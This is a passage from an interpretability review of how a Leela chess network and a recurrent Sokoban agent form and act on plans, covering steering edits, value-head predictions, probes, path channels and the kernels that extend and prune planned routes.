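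Steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so it does more than recover solutions the network had already found. It probably makes the network more aggressive in general, which helps because puzzle solutions are so often forcing. It solved a larger share of the forgotten puzzles in the same collection, 62.4%, as we would expect if late caution had suppressed their solutions. But those solutions had also come closer to being chosen without steering, so they may have needed less steering to be played.

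The edit is large, half the length of a typical activation vector, and the 71.7% was measured only on puzzles the unedited network had failed, so it doesn't count any puzzles the edit might make the network get wrong. A network steered like this might play worse in ordinary games. The evidence supports a learned preference for safe play as one important cause of the errors, but the team hasn't identified the mechanism that produces this preference.

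Lin and colleagues describe a similar error in a newer Leela network. White can mate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. The probability of the mating move rises to 91.7% if White's pawn on g2 is absent, and to 90.6% if the pawn stays but the researchers remove the internal feature that registers it. They conclude that the network overvalues defensive considerations here. The intermediate steps of their explanation have much weaker support, because editing those steps changed no move's probability by more than four percentage points. The example also covers only one position, so it illustrates the safety account but adds little statistical support.

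### What the value head predicts

Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's value head on the positions after the correct move and after the move the network preferred. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it assigned a higher win probability to the position after the correct move.

The two predictions are for positions one move later, and each comes from a separate run of the network. On the puzzle position itself, the value head usually misses the win too, so the predictions don't show that the network found the winning move and then played another.

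| Puzzles | Win | Draw | Loss | Win, after the correct move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 88.6% |

In the f1 puzzle, the predicted chance of winning is 1.4% before the queen's capture and 99.8% after it, so the two heads' outputs don't conflict for the same position. A player without search never gets the second prediction, because it runs the network only on the current position.

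The team also compared the value head's prediction with an average over the network's own possible moves. If π(m) is the probability of move m and V(m) the predicted chance of winning after it, the average is

V̂ = Σ_m π(m) · V(m).

For the forgotten puzzles this comes to 23.0%, close to the 21.6% that the value head predicts directly. More than half of the 23.0% comes from the correct move, which has an average probability of 16.9% and which the value head estimates will win about three quarters of the time. On average, then, the value head predicts how well the game will go given the moves the network is likely to play, as we should expect from training on the results of self-play games.

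Earlier work on AlphaZero, whose design Leela follows, found the opposite kind of error. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) checked AlphaZero's predictions against the true value of every legal position in a game. In many positions, the policy picked a winning move while the value head predicted a loss. These cases would be hard to explain if the policy relied on the value head's prediction to choose moves.

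### Is the value head an outcome target?

The value head doesn't count as an outcome target because it doesn't guide the choice of action. The policy and value heads take the same final activations as input, but neither receives the other's output. Swapping the value head's outputs for winning and losing would therefore not change the policy's moves.

The policy could still use an estimate of the game's result contained in the shared layers. Lin and colleagues found a feature in the last layer of the newer network that is active across the whole board when the predicted result is very good, and another for very bad positions. The information is therefore present near the output, but this doesn't show that it influences the choice of move, and the features appear too late to direct a search in earlier layers.

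The value head also represents something broader than an end state, since a predicted 60% chance of winning doesn't specify the final position or whether the game will end in mate or resignation. A looser definition of an outcome target could include such a prediction, but only if the policy used it to choose moves.

### Training did not call for the error

The self-play search that supplied the policy's training data favors the correct move in nearly all the forgotten puzzles, rather than the quiet moves the policy prefers. Sandmann and colleagues ran this search on each puzzle, with the settings that had generated those data. On average, 93.1% of the search visits went to the correct move, and it was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. The policy learned to match search results, so if these positions had occurred in training, it would have learned to give the solution nearly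 all the probability.

The 93.1% figure is a reconstruction, because an earlier model guided the original training searches. But the margin is so large that using a different model to guide the search would probably not reverse the conclusion. The training objective did not reward the error, which is a failure to generalise.

Training may leave this error in place because the final layer helps on more positions than it harms. The training loss falls as the policy comes closer to the search's preferences. Compared with a reading from layer 13, the final layer lowers the average loss on solved puzzles from 1.026 to 0.523 and raises it on forgotten puzzles from 1.716 to 2.223. These changes are almost equal in size, so the final layer reduces the loss overall if positions like the solved puzzles are more common. Solved puzzles outnumber forgotten ones by nearly three to one in the two puzzle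 sets. In ordinary games, where sound sacrifices are rare, a cautious last step is likely to help even more often.

### What search adds

The complete chess engine does use the value head to choose moves. Its search averages the value head's predictions into each move's score, and a good score can outweigh a low initial probability from the policy. In the f1 puzzle, the policy initially gives the queen's capture a 6% probability, but the value head predicts a near-certain win when the search first evaluates the resulting position.

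The table gives the share of forgotten puzzles in which the engine plays the correct first move. With a search budget of one position, the engine plays the move its policy rates highest.

| Search budget (positions) | Policy from the final layer | Policy from layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

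The final layer makes these puzzles harder to solve at every search size. It helps on the solved puzzles, but a short search removes most of that advantage. The policy from layer 13 finds 76.7% of their solutions without search and 98.6% when the search examines eight positions. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports that AlphaZero similarly depended on search, playing optimally with it but not with its policy network alone.

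In 49 of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, the reconstructed training search still ranked a wrong move above the correct one. In most of these, the value head wrongly rated the position after the correct move as losing, so the search rarely visited it.

The engine as a whole therefore has an explicit outcome target. It compares moves by their predicted results, and swapping the value head's win and loss outputs would make it steer towards lost positions. But programmers wrote the comparison procedure, and the program scores checkmates by the rules of chess, without using the network. So the engine's target is not evidence that training produced a target inside the policy network.

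### The four tests applied to the chess network

| Test | Policy network alone | Engine with search |
|---|---|---|
| Can the end state be read from the activations? | Partly: the expected result, and some mating squares in a newer network | Yes, the program represents results explicitly |
| Does editing it redirect play towards the edited end? | Not shown | Yes, by design |
| Does the network compute and compare consequences? | It looks ahead in some positions, but comparison by outcome is not shown | Yes, through the written search |
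| Does it settle the choice when tendencies disagree? | Not shown for an end state, and look-ahead often loses | Usually, given enough search |

The best candidate for a represented end state is a feature that Lin and colleagues found in layer 13 of the newer network. It tends to be active on squares where the player's queen or rook can give mate, although only 64.5% of its activations fit this pattern. In the h7 puzzle, the researchers inserted a signal that normally marks squares defended by an enemy rook. The mate feature's activation on h7 fell by 31.5%, and the probability of the mating move fell from 28.8% to 9.3%. This edit made the mate look unavailable. To pass the second test, an edit would have to activate the mate feature on a different square and make the network play for mate there.

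On the third test, Cruz showed that the network can process more than one line of play, but the lines seem to interact very little before the output. Lin and colleagues measured this interaction in positions where the newer network strongly preferred one move. When they removed a feature supporting a move, later features supporting the same move changed by 67.1% on average, while those supporting the competing move changed by only 1.8%. No experiment has shown that the moves' scores estimate the outcome.

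The forgotten puzzles bear most directly on the fourth test. The network can represent a line that ends in mate, use it to raise the probability of the first move, and still play a quieter move. In the solved puzzles, the network plays the solution it found by looking ahead, but we don't know how often a preference for safety favored a different move. The policy network has learned to look ahead in some positions, but the evidence doesn't show that it has an outcome target.

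## Does the Sokoban agent hold a plan, and does the plan drive its moves?

The Sokoban agent keeps a map of the pushes and steps it will make, and editing that map often sends it along a route the researchers chose. The evidence for a plan is stronger than in chess because the map can extend dozens of moves ahead and the edits redirect the agent rather than only disrupting its play. The agent also learned from reward alone, without a search algorithm to imitate.

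### A puzzle without an undo button

The player in Sokoban moves one square up, down, left or right. Moving into a box pushes it one square further, unless a wall or another box is in the way, in which case nothing moves. The player can't pull boxes. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets in an 8-by-8 area, and the player has about 120 moves to get every box onto a target.

The player can't pull boxes, so many pushes can't be undone. A box pushed into a corner, for example, stays there. Bush and colleagues built a set of levels with a subtler trap. One target lies at the mouth of a dead-end corridor, with a box right beside it, and a second box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target earns a point at once but blocks the corridor, so the player can never reach the far box. The right first move is to push the near box out of the way.

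Taufeeque and colleagues gave the agent −0.1 per move, +1 per box on a target and +10 for finishing. The median solution in the standard training set takes 30 moves, so it earns 4 + 10 − 3 = 11. Training also discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.97 per move, which reduces a bonus of 10 that is 30 moves away to about 4, still far more than the quick point at the corridor's entrance.

### From the picture to a move

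Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced the DRC design. In DRC(3,3), the network gets from the board to a move as follows:

1. Two convolutional layers turn the picture of the board into a stack of channels.
2. Three recurrent layers process this stack in order. Each has a memory of 32 channels, so it stores 32 numbers for every square.
3. The third layer's output goes back into the first, and all three layers run again. Each run is a tick, and there are three ticks per move.
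4. After the last tick, a final block combines all the squares and outputs the move probabilities and the value estimate.

At each tick, a recurrent layer computes four numbers, f, i, j and o, for every square and channel. It then updates its memory c and its output h:

c_new = f · c_old + i · j

h_new = o · tanh(c_new)

The number f, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory the layer keeps. The product i · j is the new information, and o controls how much of the memory the layer passes on. All four depend mainly on the square and its eight neighbours, so detailed information spreads about one square per layer. The layers also receive the average and maximum of each channel over the whole board.

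The memory carries over from one move to the next, so the agent can work on a plan over several moves. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) suggests that this helps. It compared Sokoban agents with roughly equal computation per move. The best agent with a memory had four layers and earned more reward than the best agent without one, which had eight.

### What behaviour alone suggested

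Guez and colleagues proposed that a planning agent should generalise to new situations, learn from little data and make good use of extra time. They deliberately did not consider what happens inside the network.

Their agent did well on all three. It solved 99% of unseen standard levels, compared with 84% for I2A, a system with a built-in procedure for imagining future moves. When trained on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on test levels than on training levels, compared with a gap of 33.5 points for a smaller DRC. On boards with seven boxes instead of four, its success rate fell by only 3.5 points. When it was forced to stand still for up to ten steps at the start, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, which a weaker network had failed ten times.

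The gain from standing still is the most informative result because the board doesn't change during those steps. The improvement must come from changes inside the network, which could be a plan forming or heuristics that take time to settle.

### Reading the plan square by square

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3), which solves 97.3% of unseen standard levels, and looked for two concepts in its memory. Each concept labels every square as up, down, left, right or never.

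- Agent approach direction is the direction from which the agent will next enter the square.
- Box push direction is the direction in which the next box to leave the square will go.

Suppose the agent is going to push a box two squares right and then one square up. The box's current square and the next one are labeled "right", and the third is labeled "up". The square where the box ends up is labeled "never", unless the agent will push a box off it later. The team let the agent finish each level and then worked out the labels from the record of its moves.

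These labels form a map of the agent's plan. The team also tested whether the plan is arranged by time, using probes that read a whole layer and predicted the agent's action one to ten moves ahead. These probes did only modestly better than probes on the raw board, even though they had 64 times as many parameters as the smallest map probes. The plan therefore seems to be arranged by place instead of by time. A map like this can still meet Taufeeque's definition of a causally represented plan, which concerns what the agent will do in a given future situation. But as Taufeeque and colleagues point out, the box directions don't give the order in which the agent will move the boxes or its path from one box to the next.

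The smallest probe sees only the 32 memory activations at one square, and a larger one sees a 3 by 3 patch. The baseline probes see the same squares of the raw board. Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could be highly accurate by always giving that answer. The team therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision P (how many of the squares that a probe labels "up" really are "up") with recall R (how many of the real "up" squares it finds):

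F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The table averages the published F1 scores over the five labels, giving each label equal weight.

| Concept | Probe's view | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | One square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach direction | 3 by 3 patch | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push direction | One square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
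| Box push direction | 3 by 3 patch | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

A wider view helps the baseline much more than it helps the probes on the agent's memory, so the network stores most of its information about a square's future at that square.

The baseline is fairly easy to beat because a small patch of the raw board contains no information about distant boxes and targets, whereas the network's activations can combine information from the whole board. The gap shows only that the network brings relevant information to each square.

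### How the plans take shape

The team used the one-square probes to draw the agent's map of box pushes at successive moments. The drawings show several patterns:

- Forward building: a route starts at a box and grows towards a target.
- Backward building: a route starts at a target and grows towards a box.
- Parallel building: several routes grow during the same tick.
- Revision: a short route that can't work gives way to a longer one, or one of two boxes heading for the same target gets a different target.

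All of this evidence is qualitative. It consists of five examples of each pattern, on levels the team designed to make plans easy to see, with no count of how often each pattern occurs. The examples in which the team changed the board during play have the same limits. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the map changed to a route around it in all five examples, but when a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route, the map changed in only three of five.

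In 1,000 levels, the team forced the agent to stand still for five steps, or 15 ticks. Over those ticks, the decoded map became a better predictor of the agent's later behavior.

The other result comes from levels with corridors of different lengths, 80 levels for each length. With a corridor of two squares, the agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time. It needed two extra steps to reach that rate with ten squares and three with fourteen. We would expect this if a route has to grow back from the far end before it can affect the choice at the entrance. In the examples the team drew, the agent's map at first includes the greedy push. A path then extends backwards from the far box, and when it reaches the corridor's entrance, the map changes to pushing the near box aside.

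Bush and colleagues take such revisions as signs that the agent evaluates its plans, which their definition of planning requires. The corridor levels do show that a distant consequence can make the agent drop an attractive first move. But the network might do this without rating either plan, if it has a rule that a square on the agent's own path must stay free of boxes. That rule would cancel the greedy push as soon as the path reached the entrance.

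### Sending the agent the long way round

To test whether the map affects behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In one kind, the agent has to walk to the area with the boxes, and in the other, it has to push a box to a target. They drew 25 levels of each kind and reflected and rotated them to get 200. Without edits, the agent takes the short route.

The edit adds a probe's direction w for the chosen label to the memory g at a square:

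g′ = g + w.

The team added "never" to the squares of the short route at every step. It also added the appropriate direction to the square at the start of the long route, until the agent moved onto that square or pushed the box off it. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table compares the success rates with those for vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

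| Layer edited | Agent's route | Random vectors | Box's route | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors' results for the agent's route vary widely between sets, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points over five sets at layer 3. This may be because any strong disturbance along the short route can divert the agent from it. The box result at layer 3 is more convincing, because random vectors almost never produced it.

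The "never" labels raise a similar doubt, since they might act like a wall across the short route instead of changing a plan. When the team dropped them and edited only the long route, the success rate fell in both kinds of level, but much less for boxes than for the agent's own path. So the evidence that an edit can write a new route into the plan is stronger for boxes than for the agent's path.

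A second experiment used the edits to improve the agent's play. On 200 corridor levels, the agent solved none without extra time and the vast majority with it. The team then withheld the extra time and added a single arrow, marking either the agent's later step into the corridor or the push that moves the near box aside. With suitable layers and strengths, this edit let the agent solve levels it otherwise always failed, which general damage to the network is very unlikely to do.

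At layer 2, marking the step into the corridor worked very well, but marking the push did no better than random vectors. At layer 3, marking the push was much more effective than marking the step. The team suggests that the network detects conflicts between planned routes at layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3, and that layer 3 then updates the box routes.

### Plans and the use of extra time emerge together

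Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the agent after every million moves for the first 50 million of its 250 million training moves. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels it solved with five extra steps. The copies whose maps the probes could read well were also the ones that solved more levels with the extra steps.

Many abilities improve early in training, so this correlation could arise even if the map did not contribute to the gain. However, the copies that solved more levels with extra time were also those whose maps became more accurate during that time. This is still a correlation, but it links the gain more specifically to improvement in the plan.

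### Predicting pushes fifty moves ahead

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a tougher test on an agent they trained for about two billion moves. They used the hard levels of the standard collection, which a strong network had failed ten times, instead of purpose-built levels. Their two probes read all three layers at one square. One predicts which way a box will leave the square, and the other predicts which way the agent will leave it.

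The box probe's F1 score is 86.4%, and it predicts at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happen. A typical solution on the standard levels takes fewer than 50 steps. The 90% figure covers only pushes the agent made, so unlike the F1 score, it doesn't account for predicted pushes that never happened. The team also left out the first five steps of each level because the plan is still forming then.

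To measure causal effect, the team edited the activations to change the direction a probe predicted, then checked whether the agent's action changed to match.

| Probe | F1 score | Average effect | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |

The average effect is the proportion of edits that succeed. For the best case, the team tries all three other directions and counts a success if the agent follows any of them without immediately making the level unsolvable. They added this measure because a low average can partly reflect bad edits. The agent often doesn't follow an edit that would, for example, push a box against a wall it can't be moved away from.

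Allowing three attempts makes an edit more likely to succeed, so 82.5% is a generous figure. But the agent-direction probe reaches only 20.7% with the same three attempts, so the number of attempts doesn't explain the box result. The average of 49.3% is a better estimate of how often one arbitrary change to the box plan controls the next move on a hard level.

#### Why the agent's own path seems to matter less

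The figures for the agent's path are far below the 98.8% that Bush's team achieved, but the experiments differ. Bush's team edited many squares, repeated the edits and chose levels in which the agent first has a long walk. Taufeeque's team edited one square at a time on crowded boards, where pushing a box often determines where the agent must go. In a later paper, Taufeeque and colleagues directly edited the channels that hold the agent's path and raised the best result from 20.7% to 53.2%. They attribute the remaining gap to the measure covering all moves, when these channels affect the agent only while it isn't pushing a box.

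The choice of concept may also contribute. Taufeeque's probe predicts the direction in which the agent leaves a square, which Bush's team found harder to read than the direction from which it enters.

Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the network relies mainly on box directions and secondarily on the agent's path. In a simple level with two equally good paths, the unedited agent walked three steps to the right, came back and then went left. When the team edited its planned path on the first step, the agent committed to one side. In a nearly empty level, the team controlled the box plan for four moves and the agent followed it. When they stopped, the agent switched to a shorter route. A memorised route would not have adapted like this, so the network seems to revise its plan as it plays.

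### What the agent gains from extra time

During a thinking step, the network receives the same board again and its chosen action has no effect. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps at the start raise the success rate on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points. Beyond 16 steps, the rate falls slightly. With six steps, the agent solves 6.9% of all medium levels that it had failed without them, but fails 2.2% that it had solved. It also finishes another 19% with a higher total reward.

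The decoded plans become longer and more accurate during these steps. In the levels that the agent solves only with the extra time, it puts its first box on a target about four moves too early when it doesn't get that time. This is the same greedy error as in the corridor levels, though nobody designed these levels to provoke it.

Levels that need more thinking steps tend to have longer solutions, but the number of thinking steps does not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine to solve the level. This suggests that the network probably doesn't work through positions as A* does.

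### Pacing

The agent sometimes walks in a small loop without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues propose that training favours these loops because they give the network time to develop its plan before it makes an irreversible push. A loop of four moves reduces the agent's reward by only 0.4, compared with the 10 points it gets for finishing.

They recorded 13,702 loops on medium levels, most of which began in the first five moves. On hard levels, they compared steps inside loops with steps taken at the same point in other levels.

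| Measure | In loops | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score of the box plan at the start | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| Gain in F1 score per step, in percentage points | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Squares added to the plan per step | 2.03 | 1.37 |

The plan's accuracy improves 60% faster during loops. Part of this difference may arise because the plan starts out less accurate in loops and so has more room to improve. The comparison doesn't rule this out, because it matches steps by time but not by the quality of the plan.

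Experiments that intervene on the loops avoid this problem. Six thinking steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early loops. Another experiment replaced individual loops with the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps, so the loops mattered mostly for the time they took.

The original agent could not wait, so the team trained new agents that could. The penalty for waiting was set between 0.05 and 0.1, while the penalty for moving stayed at 0.1. Agents waited more often when the penalty for waiting was smaller. The total number of steps spent looping or waiting stayed roughly constant, which suggests that waiting replaced many of the loops. If the loops had been simple navigation errors, giving the agents a way to pass the time with a smaller penalty should not have replaced them.

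Taufeeque and colleagues call most of the pacing deliberate. The experiments support this in the sense that training favours delay while the plan is incomplete, but they don't show that the network represents a decision to delay. A probe for whether the agent was in a loop reached an F1 score of only 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes. A policy that switches between routes until one becomes clearly stronger would pace in much the same way.

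## How does the Sokoban agent build its plan?

The network marks short pieces of path beside the boxes and the targets, then lengthens them square by square until they meet. Negative values at walls erase pieces that lead nowhere, and where two directions compete on one square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2026; first version titled *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes this process. The probes had shown that the agent holds a plan and acts on it. This paper locates the plan in individual channels and examines the weights between them, so it can explain how the plan at one tick produces the plan at the next.

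### Path channels

The team inspected all 96 channels in the three recurrent layers, 32 per layer, and could label 75. In a box-down channel, for example, activation is strong on every square from which the player will later push a box down. Some channels mark these squares with negative values, and many are offset from the board by a square or two, which the team corrected for.

| Group | Channels | What they mark |
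|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The direction in which a box will leave a square |
| Agent movement | 10 | The direction in which the agent will leave a square |
| Combined path | 29 | Two or more of these directions together |
| Grid next action | 4 | The agent's next move, on the agent's own square |
| Pooled next action | 4 | The agent's next move, over the whole board |
| Entity | 8 | Mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
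| No label | 21 | Unclear |

The first three groups contain 59 channels, which the team calls path channels. These channels hold the same map of future pushes and steps that the probes decoded.

A map with one arrow per square can't show two boxes passing through the same square in different directions. The network avoids this limit by using short-term channels for roughly the next 10 moves and long-term channels for moves about 10 to 50 ahead. The paper lists 7 of the 20 box channels and 1 of the 10 agent channels as long-term.

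Suppose the player will push one box right across a square and later push another box down from the same square. The long-term box-down channel marks the square well in advance. The short-term box-right channel suppresses the short-term box-down channel there, keeping it inactive until the first box has moved on. The mark then passes from the long-term box-down channel to the short-term one.

Together, the channels predict moves up to 50 steps ahead with an AUC above 95%. This means that, given one square where a particular move will happen and one where it won't, the activations rank the two correctly more than 95% of the time. The figure isn't comparable with the probes' F1 scores, because F1, unlike AUC, depends on how rare the marked squares are.

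The team also checked the labels by trying to reconstruct each channel from simple maps of the board. Five maps showed the present contents, such as floor and empty targets, and twelve showed future moves. For the box channels, the reconstructions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real activations, compared with 0.21 using only the present contents. For the combined channels, the figures were 0.48 and 0.23. The unlabelled channels reached 0.40 with the future moves and 0.16 without them, so some of them probably carry parts of the plan too.

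### Erasing the channels' memory

If the path channels hold the plan, erasing it from them should make the agent play worse. The team tested this with the gentler form of ablation, which erases what the channels have carried over from earlier moves but still lets them operate within a move.

Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, while erasing the memory of the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Because the two groups differ in size, the team also erased the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels, which lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

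These appear to be relative falls, since the paper elsewhere reports a fall of 100% when the network solves no levels. The unedited agent solves 76.6% of these levels. If the falls are relative, the agent would still solve about 32% without memory in any path channel, 45% without memory in 37 of them, and 69% without memory in the other channels.

The result is good evidence that the network stores its plan in the path channels. It doesn't show that the other channels are unimportant, because the network can recompute the position of a target or the next move whenever it needs to. The 32% figure also suggests that the agent can solve many levels with a plan it rebuilds almost from scratch at every move.

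### Why the probes did worse

The team tested the labels by editing channels to make the agent take a different action. The table gives the edits' success rates over 10,000 moves, along with the earlier results for the probes.

| What the team edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7% |
| Grid next-action channels | 98.9% |
| Box and agent channels together | 88.1% |
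| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Agent channels | 53.2% |
| Box probe (earlier paper) | 82.5% |
| Agent probe (earlier paper) | 20.7% |

All the scores are best-case figures, because an edit counts as a success if it works for any one of the alternative actions. The near-perfect scores for the next-action channels provide little evidence about planning, because those channels come just before the output and editing them overwrites the decision.

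The probes did worse partly because they gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. A combined channel, for example, may correlate closely with the box plan without causing the next push.

The probes read both each layer's memory c and its output h. When the team replaced c with its average at the start of every move, the solve rate fell by 21%, but when they did the same to h, the agent solved no levels. The plan therefore passes from one tick to the next mostly through h. Edits to c may have weakened the probes' effect further, though nobody has tested this separately.

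For boxes, the improvement over the probe is only 3.8 percentage points, and both figures have margins of error above 2 points. The earlier tests also used the hard levels, while the later paper uses medium ones unless it states otherwise. The improvement for the agent's own path is much too large for the margins of error or the difference in difficulty to explain.

Single channels are convenient units of analysis in this network. In their earlier paper, Taufeeque and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders, a standard tool for splitting activations into separate features. The autoencoder features for the agent's actions scored on average 5.9 points lower on F1 than single channels, which can be read directly.

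### From the picture to a path

A kernel is the small grid of weights that connects one channel to another. The network applies the same kernel at every square, so the kernel's weights show how a mark on one square affects the squares around it. Taufeeque and colleagues reconstruct the following process from these weights.

1. Input kernels start the paths. In a box-right channel, they mark squares just to the right of a box, where it would go if the player pushed it right. They also mark squares just to the left of a target, from which pushes to the right would bring a box there.
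2. Extension kernels lengthen the paths. A forward kernel carries a mark one square on in the direction of the push, and a backward kernel carries it one square back. Turn kernels connect channels for different directions, so a path can go round a corner.
3. Negative values stop the paths. Left alone, extension would run past the target, back over the box or into a wall. Signals from the picture and from the entity channels cancel the marks there.
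4. The same extension kernels also carry negative values. If a path runs into a wall, the negative value at the wall travels back along the path and erases it.
5. Short-term channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square. The strongest direction wins, which the team calls a winner-takes-all mechanism. Long-term channels are exempt, so plans for later survive.
6. The agent channels copy the box path, shifted by one square, because the player has to stand behind a box to push it. They then extend a path from the agent to that square. The next-action channels pick out the part of the path on the agent's own square, and the final block turns it into a move.

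In symbols, let P_a(x) be the activation on square x in a channel for direction a, and let δ_a be a step of one square in that direction. In idealised form, the extension kernels add

- w_s · P_a(x) to P_a(x + δ_a), going straight on
- w_s · P_a(x) to P_a(x − δ_a), going straight back
- w_t · P_a(x) to P_b(x + δ_a), turning from direction a to direction b.

The turn kernel also works from the second direction back to the first. The straight weight w_s is larger than the turning weight w_t, so paths tend to run straight until something stops them.

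The network has channels for the same direction in different layers, so it can move a mark several squares in one tick. On a 20 by 20 level, marks extended 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target by the fourth tick.

### A small level by hand

The mouse's nine-square board, with its wall on b2, can serve as an example again. A box is on a3, in the top-left corner, and a target is on c1, in the bottom-right. Walls run below and to the right of the board, but the floor above and to the left is free, so the player can get behind the box. The player can get the box to the target by pushing it down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice.

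To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that marks move one square per tick and that the picture acts only in the first tick. Let D and R be the activations for "down" and "right" on the box's square. At each later tick, they change as follows, with a maximum of 1:

D′ = 1.6 · D − 0.5 · R

R′ = 1.5 · R − 0.5 · D

"Down" and "right" each strengthen themselves and weaken the other. "Down" strengthens itself slightly more, which will break the tie. These numbers are invented, but the real network's self-connection is also slightly stronger for "down" than for "right".

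| Tick | Squares marked on the left-hand route | Squares marked on the upper route | D on a3 | R on a3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a3, b1 | a3, c2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | a3, a2, a1, b1 | a3, b3, c3, c2 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 3 | All four | All four | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| 4 | All four | All four | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| 5 | All four | All four | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| 6 | All four | b3, c3, c2 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

In tick 1, the input kernels mark the box's square in both the box-right and box-down channels. They also mark b1 in the box-right channel and c2 in the box-down channel, because pushing the box right from b1 or down from c2 would put it on the target.

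In tick 2, the forward kernels carry "down" from a3 to a2 and "right" from a3 to b3. The backward kernels carry "right" from b1 to a1 and "down" from c2 to c3. Both routes are now complete, since a push down from a2 brings the box to a1, where the map already has "right". (Marks also spread onto the player's floor beside the board, but no box is there to use them.)

In tick 3, straight extension would add "down" on a1 and "right" on c3. Both pushes would run into a wall, so the stopping signals cancel both marks. Meanwhile, the turn kernels strengthen the joins at the two corners.

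The small difference between D and R grows at every tick. By tick 6, "right" is negative on a3. From tick 7, the forward kernel carries the negative value to b3, then c3, then c2, erasing the upper route. The agent channels mark "down" on the square above a3, where the player must stand to make the first push, and the agent walks there and pushes.

The real network does much the same on a level with two equally good paths. Both paths are visible by the second tick and are similarly strong on the box's square. The network chooses between them on the sixth tick, and the paths continue to grow until the eighth. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both paths stayed active. This test covers only one level, but it directly targets the proposed mechanism.

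The winner-takes-all weights appear early in training. For the first 10 million steps, the weights between the short-term box channels are close to zero. By 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training, each direction strengthens itself and weakens the others. The weights then grow but keep this pattern. In the earlier paper, most of the agent's gain from thinking steps had appeared by 70 million training steps. This timing is consistent with these weights contributing to the gain, though many other things improve over the same period.

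### Backing out of a dead end

On a larger board, a path can grow a long way before it turns out to be blocked. The team built a 20 by 20 level to test this case, with three important places, D1, D2 and D3.

The network extends one path forward from the box and another backward from the target. The backward path grows against the direction of the pushes, so growing upwards represents pushes down. When this path reaches D1, it can continue straight up in the box-down channel or turn into a box-right channel. Straight extension is stronger, so the path continues up to D2, where it meets a wall. It then turns and continues in the box-right channel until it meets another wall at D3.

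The activation on the wall at D3 is strongly negative. The path grew against the direction of the pushes, so the forward kernel, which follows that direction, carries this negative activation back along the path towards D2. This weakens the box-down marks at D1 until the other branch can take over. That branch then grows until it meets the path from the box.

*Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of conference slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, shows the collision in the sixth time step and the correct path in the tenth. Backing out and finding the other route therefore takes about four time steps, or twelve ticks.

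To test this explanation, the team changed the negative activations on the wall squares near D3 to positive ones of the same size. The network then failed to back out and drew a path straight through the wall. This result is convincing because the edit changed only the sign of the activations, and the plan failed as the explanation predicts.

They also tried the edit on 512 levels, at moments when a mark in the plan lost more than half its strength in one step, just after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. They say the short-term figure is lower because negative values in those channels also come from competition between directions and from rules that prevent irreversible mistakes. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by separating these cases.

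The experiment supports the claim that negative values travel along paths in ordinary levels. We can't tell from it how often the agent needs this spread to solve those levels, because the team didn't report how the edit affected the solve rate. An earlier study from the same line of research, *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, describes a similar spread of negative values in a network trained to draw maze solutions.

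### A partial model of the game

Planning programs normally contain a transition model, a rule that gives the next state of the game for every state and action. For a single box in Sokoban, the rule is that a push in direction a moves the box from x to x + δ_a, unless something is in the way. The forward kernels contain this shift for each of the four directions, and the backward kernels contain its reverse. The stopping signals handle the case where a wall is in the way. The network learned all this from reward, without being trained to predict the next board.

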